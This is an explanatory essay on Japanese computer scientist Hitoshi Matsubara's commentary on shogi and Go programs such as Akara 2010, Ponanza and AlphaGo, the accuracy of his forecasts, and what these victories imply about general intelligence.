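# Hitoshi Matsubara on AlphaGo, Ponanza and machines that beat the best human players

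## Who is Hitoshi Matsubara, and which matches did he comment on?

Hitoshi Matsubara (born 1959) is a Japanese computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence and games, especially shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. He helped run the project behind Akara 2010, a shogi system that beat the women's champion Ichiyo Shimizu in October 2010. He was president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol four games to one. Go is an ancient Chinese game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones. Around the same time, Issei Yamamoto's shogi program Ponanza beat several professionals and, in 2017, the holder of the Meijin title, the oldest and most prestigious in shogi.

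Matsubara discussed these victories in a long 2016 interview in *Japan SPOTLIGHT*, the magazine of the Japan Economic Foundation (JEF), and in lecture slides, articles in computing societies' journals, and remarks to reporters. The slides only outline his points, often in a line or two each.

### Career

Matsubara entered the University of Tokyo in 1977 and soon wrote his first program, which was meant to play shogi. He wrote it in Fortran, and it never worked properly. In his column *人生はゲームだ（前編）* (2023) ("Life Is a Game, Part One"), he recalled that shogi was too hard for a student who had only begun to teach himself programming, and that his first success was a later program that solved checkmate problems. AI had a poor reputation at the university. According to TJF's profile *Making Artificial Intelligence with Feeling* (2017), one professor called it "rubbish", and the robotics professor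 who took Matsubara on as a graduate student admitted to knowing nothing about it.

Games had an even worse reputation as a research subject. Matsubara earned his doctorate in 1986 with work on images and robots and joined the state-run Electrotechnical Laboratory. He wrote shogi programs "secretly at home", as he put it in Acaric's interview *From the Winter Age of AI, to the Frontier and the Advocacy*, and revealed this work only after he turned thirty. When he tried to buy shogi books with research money, the office phoned to question him and made him write a justification. He also recalls an international computing conference whose Japanese hosts refused to hold the customary chess tournament for programs because they feared it would discredit the field.

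In the column he blames this prejudice for Japan's late start in AI. His grievance colours that judgement, and he has been more measured elsewhere. Work on shogi programs began about 25 years after work on chess programs, which he attributed mainly to the difficulty of shogi and only secondarily to the hostility. He also concedes that he wrote very few papers on shogi himself, because he soon moved from research to promotion.

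In 2000 he became a professor at Future University Hakodate, in northern Japan. He moved to the University of Tokyo in April 2020 and retired in March 2024, according to the university's notice *令和5年度退職教員の紹介* ("Retiring Staff, 2023"). He was president of JSAI from 13 June 2014 to 24 June 2016, according to its list of past presidents, so he was in office during the Lee Sedol match but not the matches of 2017. Two weeks before he stepped down, the society held a Go match in Kitakyushu between the Japanese program Zen and the professional Yoko Takemiya. According to the flyer, *コンピュータ囲碁 vs人間の棋士* (2016) ("Computer Go vs a Human Player"), Zen would start with two stones, so the organisers still thought a leading Japanese program needed a handicap three months after AlphaGo's victory.

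### Akara 2010

In 2007 Matsubara sat on the board of the Information Processing Society of Japan, the country's largest computing society, which wanted an event for its fiftieth anniversary in 2010. After a board meeting he went out for drinks with the secretary-general and Hideyuki Nakashima, the society's vice-president and the head of Matsubara's university. The three decided that, with a concerted effort, a computer could beat a top shogi professional by the anniversary, which would also advertise the society. In *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋* ("Professional Players versus Computer Shogi"), his account of the match, Matsubara notes that they were still enthusiastic after sobering up. The society set up a committee in 2008 with Nakashima as chairman and Matsubara as his deputy.

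They needed the consent of the Japan Shogi Association, the professionals' organisation, which since 2005 had forbidden its members to play computers without permission. They planned to play a women's professional in early 2009, a male professional that autumn and a top title-holder, ideally Yoshiharu Habu, in 2010. Then a likely sponsor withdrew and the financial crisis deterred the rest. The two sides eventually agreed to play one game in autumn 2010, with or without a sponsor. On 2 April 2010 officers of the computing society, in academic gowns, handed a written challenge to the association's president, Kunio Yonenaga, who wore formal kimono. Matsubara and Shiratori (2010) described the ceremony in *情報処理学会が日本将棋連盟に「コンピュータ将棋」で挑戦状* ("The Information Processing Society Challenges the Japan Shogi Association"), where Matsubara wrote that it was partly a way to find sponsors.

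Akara 2010 combined four programs, each a former winner of the world computer shogi championship: Gekisashi, GPS Shogi, Bonanza and YSS. They ran in parallel, some of them on a cluster of more than 100 computers, and voted on every move. Gekisashi, the latest champion, had three points and the others had two each. After about two minutes, each program voted for a move. If all four agreed, Akara played the move at once. If they differed, they searched further and voted again, for up to about eight minutes, and then Akara played the move with the most points. The weights ruled out ties. In a two-against-two split, the side with Gekisashi won by five points to four, but two other programs that agreed could outvote Gekisashi if no other program backed its move.

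This happened on Akara's 18th move. Shimizu had pushed a pawn to attack Akara's bishop. Gekisashi wanted to retreat the bishop, which professional commentators thought natural, and Bonanza wanted to sacrifice it. GPS Shogi and YSS preferred to take the pawn with a knight, although Shimizu could capture the knight in return, and their four points won the vote. *あから2010勝利への道* (2011) ("Akara 2010's Road to Victory"), a special journal issue that Matsubara edited, reports that YSS favoured the knight move when it looked 8 moves ahead, the retreat at 10, the sacrifice at 13 and the knight move again at 15. A vote taken at the wrong moment would have gone to Gekisashi. Many of the developers had doubted that voting would help until experiments during the project persuaded them. The method is still in use, and in 2026 Hidaka, Ota and colleagues described a shogi system that runs on 30 iPhones and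 chooses its moves by vote.

The game took place at the University of Tokyo on 11 October 2010, with three hours for each side and then one minute a move. More than 750 people came to hear the commentary. The committee had studied Shimizu's past games and chosen Akara's opening by hand, to lead to the sharp fighting that suited programs. Matsubara admits that an AI system should ideally have made this choice itself. Professionals judged the middle of the game to be even or slightly in Shimizu's favour. She spent most of her time on a difficult position and had to play the ending at a minute a move. She made a mistake and lost after 86 moves.

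A loss for Akara would have delayed a match with a top professional, and Matsubara and Nakashima had promised to shave their heads if it happened. Matsubara told reporters that Akara had a 95 per cent chance of winning, but he wrote afterwards that his private estimate was about 75 per cent. He had thought that the man in charge should sound confident. He deserves credit for admitting this, but it is also a reason to treat his public confidence about machines with some care.

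Matsubara tried to make the match fair. His team explained Akara to Shimizu and let her practise against the four programs, though on slower machines, whereas IBM had told the chess champion Garry Kasparov nothing about its computer Deep Blue before their match. Some people still thought it unfair to set 100 computers against one woman, and Matsubara answered that the amount of hardware showed how strong professionals were. Others objected that four programs should face four people. This surprised him, because engineers expect any large piece of software to consist of several programs, and he concluded that the public had begun to see each program as a separate person.

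### The matches

His direct role ended with Akara. In *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言* ("Declaration of the End of the Computer Shogi Project", 2015), the notice that closed the project, he stated that it had taken no direct part in the later Denō-sen, the series of public matches between professionals and programs. A foreign company developed AlphaGo. He was therefore a well-informed spectator of both Ponanza and AlphaGo, though he had spent his career wanting programs to win.

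| Date | Game | Program | Opponent | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov, world champion | 2 wins, 1 loss, 3 draws |
| 11 October 2010 | Shogi | Akara 2010 | Ichiyo Shimizu, women's champion | Won |
| 30 March 2013 | Shogi | Ponanza | Shinichi Sato | Won |
| October 2015 | Go | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 |
| 9–15 March 2016 | Go | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
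| April–May 2016 | Shogi | Ponanza | Takayuki Yamazaki | 2–0 |
| April–May 2017 | Shogi | Ponanza | Amahiko Sato, Meijin | 2–0 |
| May 2017 | Go | AlphaGo | Ke Jie, world number one | 3–0 |

Matsubara thought that Kasparov was probably still the better player in 1997, and that he lost because he cracked under pressure, which the computer could not feel. The Japan Times reported Shinichi Sato's defeat as the first of an active professional in a public match. It did not count Akara's earlier win over Shimizu because women's professionals hold a separate status in shogi, outside the main professional ranks. Sato had the better position until the middle of the game. According to the professional Kazuki Kimura, in *講演「人工知能について思うこと」* ("Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence"), the organisers allowed five hours a side for the Meijin's two games because they thought three too short and six too tiring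 for a human being, so haste is an unlikely explanation for the Meijin's losses.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in their official games, but Fan won two of their five unofficial ones. Matsubara gives both scores in his 2017 slides, *人工知能は世の中をどう変えるのか* ("How Will Artificial Intelligence Change the World?"), but dates the match to October 2016. This must be a slip, since DeepMind published the result in January of that year.

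### How the programs play

A chess or shogi program chooses a move by search. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on, and scores each position where it stops. It then works backwards, assuming that each side will pick its best move. A shortcut called alpha-beta avoids much of this work. If one move guarantees a score of +50, and the first reply to a second move already leads to −100, the program can drop the second move without checking any other replies.

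The earliest chess programs were designed to copy people, who consider only a few promising moves. But the programs had too little knowledge to choose those moves well, and often discarded the best one. In the 1970s programmers had their machines examine every legal move instead, and progress became steady. Matsubara compares people and chess programs to birds and aeroplanes, which both fly but on different principles. By 1997 Deep Blue was examining 200 million moves a second and looking 14 moves ahead in three minutes.

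The scores come from the evaluation function, the part of the program that rates how good a position is for one side. A crude version adds up the values of the pieces, with perhaps 100 points for a pawn and 600 for a gold general, one of the stronger defenders in shogi. Scoring how well the pieces work together is much harder, and for years programmers adjusted these values by hand, as Yoshimasa Tsuruoka, Gekisashi's developer, explained in *選手権優勝記* (2010) ("Record of a Championship Win"). Kunihito Hoki automated this work in his program Bonanza, which adjusted its values until its moves resembled those in a large number of professional games. Bonanza won the world computer championship in 2006, and most of its rivals adopted the method. By 2015 an evaluation function could have hundreds of millions of elements, according to Matsubara's slides *人工知能は世の中をどう変えるか* (2015).

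Once programs had overtaken people, they could learn less from human games. Developers turned to games that programs played against each other, which also included positions that people rarely reach, such as those in which a king escapes into the enemy camp. In self-play, a program learns from games against itself.

Matsubara explains the order in which computers beat the best human players at chess, shogi and Go by the number of possible games from the first move to the end, which is about 10¹²⁰ for chess, 10²²⁰ for shogi and 10³⁶⁰ for Go. Akara took its name from a Buddhist word for 10²²⁴, close to the shogi figure. Such estimates raise the usual number of legal moves per turn to the power of the number of turns in a typical game. Chess has about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 turns, which gives 35⁸⁰, or roughly 10¹²³. Shogi has about 80 legal moves per turn, because captured pieces can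 return almost anywhere on the board, and Go has about 250.

No program comes close to searching all the possibilities in any of these games, so the practical concern is how fast they multiply. At Deep Blue's speed, and without shortcuts, looking six moves ahead would take about nine seconds in chess, 22 minutes in shogi and two weeks in Go.

Besides size, the other half of the explanation is that a Go stone has no value of its own, and moving one stone by a single point can change the meaning of a whole group. Programmers had therefore almost given up hope of writing an evaluation function. From about 2006 they worked around the problem with Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays out many quick games from a position and counts how often each side wins. This brought Go programs to the level of a strong amateur, and Matsubara still placed them there in his slides from May 2015.

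*ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁* ("Computer Go with Deep Learning"; Ito and Muramatsu, 2016) describes how DeepMind built the missing evaluation function for AlphaGo in three stages. DeepMind first trained a neural network, a program that adjusts its internal connections to fit examples, on 30 million positions from 160,000 games, until it could predict the human player's next move 57 per cent of the time. The games came from high-ranked players on an internet server, although Matsubara's 2017 slides describe them as professionals' games. The network then played against versions of itself until it beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. Finally, DeepMind used the improved network to generate 30 million new positions with known winners, and trained a second network on them to estimate either side's chance of winning. In a match, AlphaGo used the first network to suggest moves and the second,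 together with quick simulated games, to evaluate the resulting positions. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, and Matsubara remarked in his slides on how much Google's money had mattered.

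## How well did he predict when machines would beat the best players?

Matsubara forecast shogi well and Go badly. He named a deadline for shogi about five years ahead, and the programs roughly met it. But in early 2016, weeks before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, he made the same mistake as most specialists and expected Go to take several more years.

| When he made it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
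| 2007 | A program could beat a top shogi professional by 2010 | No such match took place by then |
| October 2010 | Akara would beat Shimizu (95 per cent in public, about 75 in private) | Akara won |
| Soon after that match | Shogi programs would reach the top professionals by 2015 at the latest | He declared this achieved in autumn 2015; Ponanza beat the Meijin in 2017 |
| May 2015 | In five or six years nobody would be able to beat a shogi program | Programs were clearly stronger by 2021, but top players had stopped playing them in public |
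| Early 2016 | A Go program would beat the world champion within several years | AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016 and Ke Jie in May 2017 |
| After the Lee match | Perhaps only Ke Jie could still beat AlphaGo | Ke lost 3–0 |

### Shogi

His first target was too early. In 2007, when he and his colleagues aimed to beat a top professional by 2010, Bonanza lost a public game to Akira Watanabe, who held the Ryūō title, and the best programs were still winning some games and losing others against amateur champions. Because the sponsors then withdrew, Akara did not play anyone of Habu's rank, and nobody learned how far off the target was.

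Before the Shimizu game, Matsubara told the press that Akara had a 95 per cent chance of winning. He explained afterwards that he had meant Akara was certain to win, but took off five points because a researcher cannot say 100. Akara's single victory is consistent with both figures.

Matsubara had more evidence for the 2015 deadline, which he set in the same account. Shogi programs reached the first amateur dan, or master grade, in the mid-1990s and then gained about one dan every two years, which puts them at fifth dan in about 2003. Matsubara, an amateur fifth dan, found that he could seldom beat them from about 2005, and he knew their habits better than other players of his grade did. He was also forecasting only the last stage of their improvement. When the first shogi program appeared in 1974, the prediction was that programs would need about 50 years to reach first dan, but they took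 about 20. Forecasts for chess were even worse. Matsubara likes to recall that in the 1950s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, promised a champion chess program within ten years, and that in the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus answered that there would never be one.

In May 2015 Matsubara told an audience in Hakodate that a computer playing in earnest would already win more games than it lost against Habu, and that in five or six years no human would be able to win. The second claim implied a very large further gain in playing strength. Under the Elo rating system, a player who leads by *d* points should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game. A program just one point ahead of Habu would therefore outscore him in the long run. A lead of 400 points gives an average score of 91 per cent, and even at 800 points the weaker player should still take about one game in 100.

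The latest results seemed to contradict Matsubara. In March and April 2015, five professionals had beaten five programs 3–2 in the Denō-sen. Matsubara called this effectively a handicap match. Each program had to run on a single computer, and its developer could not change it in the months before the match, while the professionals were allowed to practise against it. One program, Selene, lost because it broke the rules of shogi. Another, AWAKE, had a flaw that an amateur had exposed in a public game some months before. Its developer knew of the flaw, but the rules prevented him from fixing it. When the professional Akutsu steered the game towards the flaw, the developer resigned in protest, early in the game. Matsubara thought this was closer to software testing than to shogi.

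He had a point about the hardware. In 2013 GPS Shogi used about 700 computers to beat Hiroyuki Miura, who ranked second in the top professional class, according to *現役プロ棋士に勝ち越したコンピュータ将棋* (2013) ("Computer Shogi Wins a Series against Active Professionals"). But a program does have a weakness if it can lose to anyone who has a copy of it and a few months to study how it plays. By limiting his claim to a program at full strength, Matsubara excluded the evidence against it and made it hard to test.

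He also worried that shogi's top players were missing their chance for a real contest. In Othello, the best human player waited until 1997 to face a computer, which beat him heavily. Matsubara feared a "tragedy of shogi" if the top players waited another four or five years, and he thought they might never play and let the machines pass them unnoticed. He was half right, since the Meijin played in 2017 but Habu did not. This also leaves his forecast for 2020 or 2021 without a proper test. In a review of the field, *コンピュータ将棋の現状 2021 春* ("The State of Computer Shogi, Spring 2021"), Takizawa (2021) took it for granted that programs had passed the top professionals and looked ahead to working out the game itself. That supports the direction of the forecast, but a program can be stronger than every human player without being unbeatable.

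### The declaration of 2015

On 11 October 2015, five years to the day after Akara's victory, the Information Processing Society of Japan ended its shogi project, saying that it had in effect achieved its aim. Matsubara, who by then chaired the project's committee, wrote the declaration. He was therefore also judging his own forecast, which had given 2015 as the latest year.

The declaration depends on what Matsubara meant by "caught up". He wrote that programs had caught up with the top professionals by February 2015, meaning that a program would probably come out ahead over a large number of games, not that it would win every time. This is a sensible test, because even a much stronger player sometimes loses, but it is almost impossible to carry out. A program with a true winning rate of 55 per cent would need roughly 270 games to show by the usual statistical standard that it was better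 than even, and no title-holder would play that many games against a machine.

Matsubara relied instead on Yoshiyuki Kotani's analysis of whether programs had reached the level of the best human players. Kotani, a founder of the Computer Shogi Association, published it in August 2014, so the date of February 2015 must have been a projection.

Researchers had ways to compare players who had never met. Hiroshi Yamashita, the developer of YSS, used programs to examine 6,500 professional and amateur games, and concluded that about 20 game records were enough to estimate anyone's strength. In *将棋名人のレーティングと棋譜分析* (2014) ("Ratings and Game Analysis of Shogi Meijin") he also found that Habu had been the strongest player for 20 years, which is why Matsubara used him as the yardstick. Such methods rely on a program to judge the moves, which makes them awkward for deciding whether programs have overtaken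 Habu.

The obvious objection to the declaration was that no top professional had lost to a program, or even played one, since the project began. Matsubara admitted this and called it regrettable. In a footnote he defined a top professional as a strong player who had held several titles, such as Meijin and Ryūō, for some years. Watanabe's 2007 game did not count because it came before the project, when programs were much weaker.

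Ponanza's two wins over Amahiko Sato in 2017 answered much of this objection, but a program exactly as strong as Sato would still win both games a quarter of the time. Including Ponanza's two wins over Takayuki Yamazaki in 2016 lowers that chance to one in 16, on the generous assumption that Yamazaki was as strong as Sato. Sato was the reigning Meijin, but he had won the title only in 2016 and held no other, so he did not quite meet Matsubara's definition. The Ponanza that beat him had also had another year and a half of work. The match is good evidence that programs had passed the leading professionals by spring 2017, but weak evidence about whether they had done so by February 2015.

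However, *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)* (2015), which appeared in the same month as the declaration, also rated the best programs level with the best people. At worst, Matsubara may have missed his deadline by a year or two. He later became less careful with his wording. In his slides of February 2017, he wrote that the programs of 2015 had "surpassed" the top professionals, and he left out the qualification about many games.

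### Go

In his May 2015 slides, Matsubara put shogi programs at professional level and Go programs at amateur fifth dan. A JSAI poster (2015) for a Go match on the same day listed Go programs at fifth or sixth dan, and the program Zen was to receive a handicap against Miori Shimosaka, who was only a second-dan professional. These ratings were reasonable. Kunihito Hoki, Bonanza's developer, had an almost identical table in his 2008 slides, with Go programs at amateur first kyū, the grade just below first dan. Go programs had therefore gained about five grades in seven years.

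Handicap stones, which the weaker player places on the board before the game starts, give a finer measure of progress. In a column of October 2013, the Go professional O Meien estimated that programs had gained about one stone a year since the arrival of Monte Carlo methods. By then they could hold their own against a leading professional with four stones. Anyone who assumed this rate would continue would have expected even games in about 2017, which would have been an excellent forecast. But O also noticed that progress had stalled over the previous year, and he doubted whether the method could ever reach professional level. In March 2015 programs were still at the level of two years earlier, beating the veteran champion Chō Chikun with four stones and losing to him with three. Ito and Muramatsu recall that specialists expected to wait about another ten years for a win without a handicap.

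There had been some warning, because in 2014 and 2015 several groups published neural networks that predicted the moves of strong players far better than earlier programs could. Other Go programmers had begun to use these networks but did not foresee that DeepMind would build a working evaluation function. Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, said in Conn's (2016) *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* that researchers had been waiting for computers to master Go but "did not expect this to happen so soon".

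Matsubara revised his view once DeepMind announced the defeat of Fan Hui in January 2016. In the abstract of his article *ゲーム情報学* ("Game Informatics"), he gave Go programs several years to beat the world champion. His 2017 slides were more specific about Lee. He recalled first thinking that the version of AlphaGo in DeepMind's paper could not possibly beat Lee, as every professional insisted, but that there might just be a chance if its learning had gone extremely well since then. He was right to be unsure about this, because the Fan and Lee matches were five months apart and a program that learns from its own games can improve a great deal in that time. But he published this recollection after he knew the result, so it deserves less credit than the shogi forecasts he published beforehand.

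Ito and Muramatsu did commit themselves in advance, in an article they submitted on 8 February 2016. They saw nothing in DeepMind's paper that would fix the known weaknesses of Monte Carlo programs, such as complicated races between two groups to capture each other. They thought Lee might draw AlphaGo into such a race and expose the weakness. But they also said that AlphaGo might overwhelm him before he had the chance, and that if Lee lost, everyone would have to accept that computers had overtaken people.

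Matsubara called AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee a complete victory for the computer, since Lee had made no serious mistakes, and credited AlphaGo with a better sense of the whole board than any human player had. He said that perhaps only Ke Jie, then 18, could still beat it. His slides still included this remark in February 2017, although another slide reported that Master, an improved AlphaGo, had just won 60 games in a row against the world's best players. Ke lost all three of his games against AlphaGo that May and called it perfect, according to *囲碁の世界チャンピオンが人工知能に負けた日* ("The Day the World Go Champion Lost to AI").

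The speed of AlphaGo's success impressed Matsubara. After the third game, Le Roux (2016) reported in *Rise of the Machines* that experts were telling reporters AI was moving faster than most people had thought. Matsubara had worked on such contests for decades, and he pointed out to *Japan SPOTLIGHT* that Google had joined in "only two or three years ago". He attributed the success partly to the field's openness, since the winners of these matches explain their methods to everyone else, and partly to computing power that he thought probably no other company had.

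Later events support the first explanation better than the second. In 2016 the Japanese program DeepZenGo, which also used deep learning, played Chō Chikun without a handicap and lost only 2–1. A year earlier he had been too strong for the best programs even when they started with three stones. Google's hardware may explain why its team was first, but much smaller teams could follow within months once they knew the method.

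This is also the best explanation of why Matsubara's approach worked for shogi and failed for Go. Shogi programs already had a usable evaluation function, and their developers kept improving it. Even Hoki's great advance was an improvement to this function. By 2010 the programs were close to the best players, and regular games against strong players showed how close. Go programs had no usable evaluation function. Their past results could show how much Monte Carlo methods had improved them, but not when somebody would find a substitute for the missing function, so the forecasters who said ten years were in effect guessing when a discovery would happen. Matsubara also had first-hand knowledge of shogi programming, whereas in Go he depended on what professionals and other researchers told him.

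### When might the singularity come?

The same problem arises on a larger scale with the singularity, the supposed point at which AI overtakes human ability in general. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it in about 2045. In his 2017 slides, Matsubara said that nobody can say when it will happen or by what measure of ability, but that things are certainly moving in that direction. He suggested, with a question mark, that it had already happened in shogi. In a lecture the next year, he expected AI to catch up with people and pass them in one field after another, but again gave no dates.

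He came closest to measuring AI's progress in his interview with Acaric, from 2020 or later. If human intelligence is the top of a mountain, he said, AI had climbed 10 per cent of the way during the boom of the 1980s and had still climbed only 30 per cent by the time of the interview. At that rate, 20 points in about 35 years, AI would need another 120 years to reach the top. He surely did not intend this calculation, since he was encouraging students to believe that there was work left to do. The calculation also assumes that the next method will be no better than the last, which is the error people had made with Go.

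Kuniyoshi Sakai, a professor at the University of Tokyo, rejected the idea of the singularity more firmly in a discussion with Habu in the magazine *Chūōkōron* in 2017. According to the Foreign Press Center Japan's summary, *AI and Humans* (2017), he said that the claims about 2045 "have no scientific basis" and that the singularity would really occur "at the point that humans give up". He feared that people who relied on AI for efficiency would lose the ability to make sound decisions themselves.

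Matsubara and Sakai agree that the date is unfounded, but they disagree about whether the outcome is settled. Matsubara thinks the machines' progress will bring it about sooner or later, while Sakai thinks it depends on whether people keep exercising their own judgement. Sakai's view is a useful warning about dependence, but it does not fit the games. Lee and Sato had not given up; they lost because the programs were better. The record of shogi and Go supports Matsubara's view, but he states it in a form that no event could refute. His shogi forecast was worth making because he gave a year and, eventually, a standard of success, so people could argue about whether it had come true.

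## What did he think the victories showed about general intelligence?

Matsubara drew two encouraging lessons from the victories, that machines can be creative and that they can keep improving after they surpass the best people. But he did not think a program that wins at Go is close to general intelligence, because most problems lack a game's clear rules and limited scope. He was right about creativity, and his explanation of the limits is broadly sound, though AI has since overcome some of the weaknesses he listed.

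### New moves

People who denied that machines could be creative had two main arguments. One, which Matsubara mentioned in a 2018 lecture, was that a program only does what its programmers tell it to do. The other was that a program that learns from human games can never surpass the people who played them. Matsubara answered in 2015 by pointing to two moves by shogi programs. As far as anyone knew, no professional had ever played them in those positions. GPS Shogi played one against Hiroyuki Miura in the last game of the 2013 Denō-sen, which it won. Ponanza found the other, and Toshiyuki Moriuchi, then the Meijin, copied it in the fifth game of his title match that year.

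A program that learns from human games can still choose moves that a professional would dismiss at a glance. The games shape its evaluation function, but the search applies this function to millions of positions that nobody has ever reached, so a move can score well because of a position many moves later. The programmers write the procedure without knowing which moves it will produce.

Moriuchi's choice is better evidence than GPS Shogi's win. A game contains many moves, and GPS Shogi had enormous computing power, so the program might have won without the new move. Moriuchi was defending a title and could have played anything, but he judged the machine's move good enough to use.

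By 2018, shogi programs had played over a million games against each other on a public server, compared with about 100,000 recorded professional games. According to Matsubara, the programs' games contained many new moves that defied human common sense, and professionals had changed their openings as a result. They played the yagura, a classic defensive formation, less often and revived an older one, the gangi. He concluded that people had seen only a tiny part of shogi and were discovering more of it through computers.

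He conceded that this was creativity within a limited world. To take it further, he began a project in 2012 to make a computer write very short stories in the style of the science-fiction writer Shinichi Hoshi. In 2015 his team entered a story for a prize named after Hoshi, and it passed the first round but did not win. Matsubara acknowledged that people had supplied almost all of the plot and the program had turned it into prose. He put the work at 80 per cent human and 20 per cent machine.

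In July 2018, five people competed in a haiku contest at Hokkaido University against a program that had learned from a large collection of haiku. Competitors had three minutes to write each poem, which had to begin with the last two characters of the one before, and haiku professionals gave marks out of ten. The human team won, but the program wrote the poem with the highest mark. Matsubara explained that AI does well when results are easy to evaluate, whereas the standards for haiku are vague and lie outside the program. A shogi program can test whether its new move wins, but the haiku program relied on the judges to evaluate its poems.

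### Beyond the human level

Matsubara also concluded that programs keep improving after they surpass people, because they can go on learning from games among themselves. In his 2017 slides, he suggested that computers might come to play a kind of shogi that people could not understand, and asked whether this was the singularity.

A shogi program that becomes far stronger is still no better at anything else, so the victories did not show general intelligence in the usual sense. They did show that machines can exceed human skill and can improve without human examples. Self-play works because the rules determine who won each game, without a human judge. Few activities outside games have rules that do this.

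Matsubara's comparison of people and chess programs to birds and aeroplanes implies that a machine need not think like a grandmaster to play as well as one. But it also suggests that a machine that matches people at one task by a different method may fail at things people find easy, just as an aeroplane flies faster than any bird but cannot land on a branch.

This has happened in Go, where it qualifies Matsubara's claim that AlphaGo judged the whole board better than people do. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 per cent when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move, yet it lost to amateurs. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones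 and then capturing the ring, a threat that KataGo failed to detect. Human experts learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs with it. KataGo's developer then added such positions to its training, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers that beat the version of December 2023 in 65 per cent of games and a stronger one from May 2024 in 56 per cent. They also put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, after which the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games against a deeply searching opponent. The same kind of trap also beat a program with a different type of neural network. Nobody has tried this on the AlphaGo that beat Lee, but KataGo learned in much the same way and is far stronger than any person. Matsubara's claim is therefore true of the positions that arise in ordinary play between strong players,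 but not of some others, including some that a beginner can learn to handle.

### Why winning at Go does not carry over

In 2018 Matsubara explained why AI had overtaken people at games first. Shogi and Go have clear rules and a limited range of things to consider, and AI is good at finding answers quickly under those conditions. People do better when the rules are unclear or the range has no limit, as in most real-world problems. A victory at Go therefore does not carry over to those problems. To use AI on a practical problem, someone must first recast it in a form like shogi or Go.

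He meant that the range is limited because nothing outside the board matters. He cannot have meant that there are few possibilities, since Go has far too many for any program to search. One of his own examples of everyday AI, the app that finds train connections, shows how a practical problem can be recast as a game. The timetable supplies the rules, the stations are the board, and the earliest arrival wins. But the app cannot determine whether the journey is worth making, or whether the traveller would prefer a slower train with a seat. A person has already settled those questions by deciding what counts as a good answer, which is often the hardest part of the problem.

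Matsubara also listed the weaknesses of the AI of 2018:

- It handled exceptions and unexpected events badly.
- It was good at interpolation, which means filling gaps between known examples, but less good at extrapolation, which means going beyond them.
- It had trouble when the framework of a problem changed.
- It could hardly create new values.
- It did not understand meaning.
- It had no motivation. A program that wrote a novel did not want to write one.
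- It had not yet solved the frame problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* distinguishes a narrow and a wide sense of the term. Most AI researchers use it for the logical problem of describing what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. Many philosophers use it for the wider problem of how anyone can decide based on what is relevant without first considering everything that is irrelevant. Matsubara has long preferred the wide sense.

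### Did he contradict himself?

Two years earlier, in his 2016 interview with *Japan SPOTLIGHT*, he had sounded much bolder. He said that the capacity to learn by itself could make AI "much wiser than a human being", and that by learning from data on human actions it might make better decisions than people even on social issues. He added that whether people could leave matters such as economic policy to AI was another question.

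The two positions are compatible as forecasts. In 2016 he was talking about what AI might eventually do, and in 2018 about what it could do "for the time being", while still expecting it to overtake people in one field after another. But his 2018 argument removes the main support for the earlier claim. Self-learning took programs past people at shogi because every game had a winner, and an economic policy has no such result. Its effects take years to appear, nobody can replay the same decade with a different policy, and people disagree about what a good outcome would be. Data on human actions wouldn't show a machine what people should have done. He may still be right about social issues, but the games give little reason to think so.

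In 2018 Matsubara said that the abilities that really matter are those that machines still lack. This may also be an example of the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. He had described this habit himself in 2015, when he said that after professionals lost to programs, more people began to claim that shogi was nothing special and had little to do with real intelligence.

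The charge is mostly unfair. He never denied that shogi takes intelligence, and he did not invent his list to console people after AlphaGo. AI had struggled with exceptions since the 1980s, when programs that imitated doctors and other experts did well on average but sometimes made mistakes that no person would make. He had published on the frame problem in 1989. Matsubara wrote in 2017 that AI is, in practice, research into whatever people can do and machines cannot. On this view, a list of AI's weaknesses is a list of work still to do. Once a machine can do something, people stop calling it AI, as happened with software that turns typed Japanese syllables into Chinese characters.

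However, the list is only useful in this way if someone can tell when a machine has overcome a weakness. That is possible for exceptions, extrapolation and changing frameworks. But Matsubara gave no test for new values, meaning and motivation, so anyone could keep saying that machines lacked them, whatever the machines did.

### The list against later evidence

AI has made its clearest gains on changing frameworks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a program must explore without instructions to work out the rules and the goal. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reported that every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the test appeared in March 2026. Six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, and 99.9 per cent on one that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's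 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels and wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand. By late November the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97 per cent in ARC Prize's *Results*, although a smaller Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored under 3 per cent.

These results show that AI does not need to be told the rules, but they do not refute the rest of Matsubara's argument. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have exact rules for the player to discover, and nothing outside the game matters, whereas a dispute between neighbours may have no such rules.

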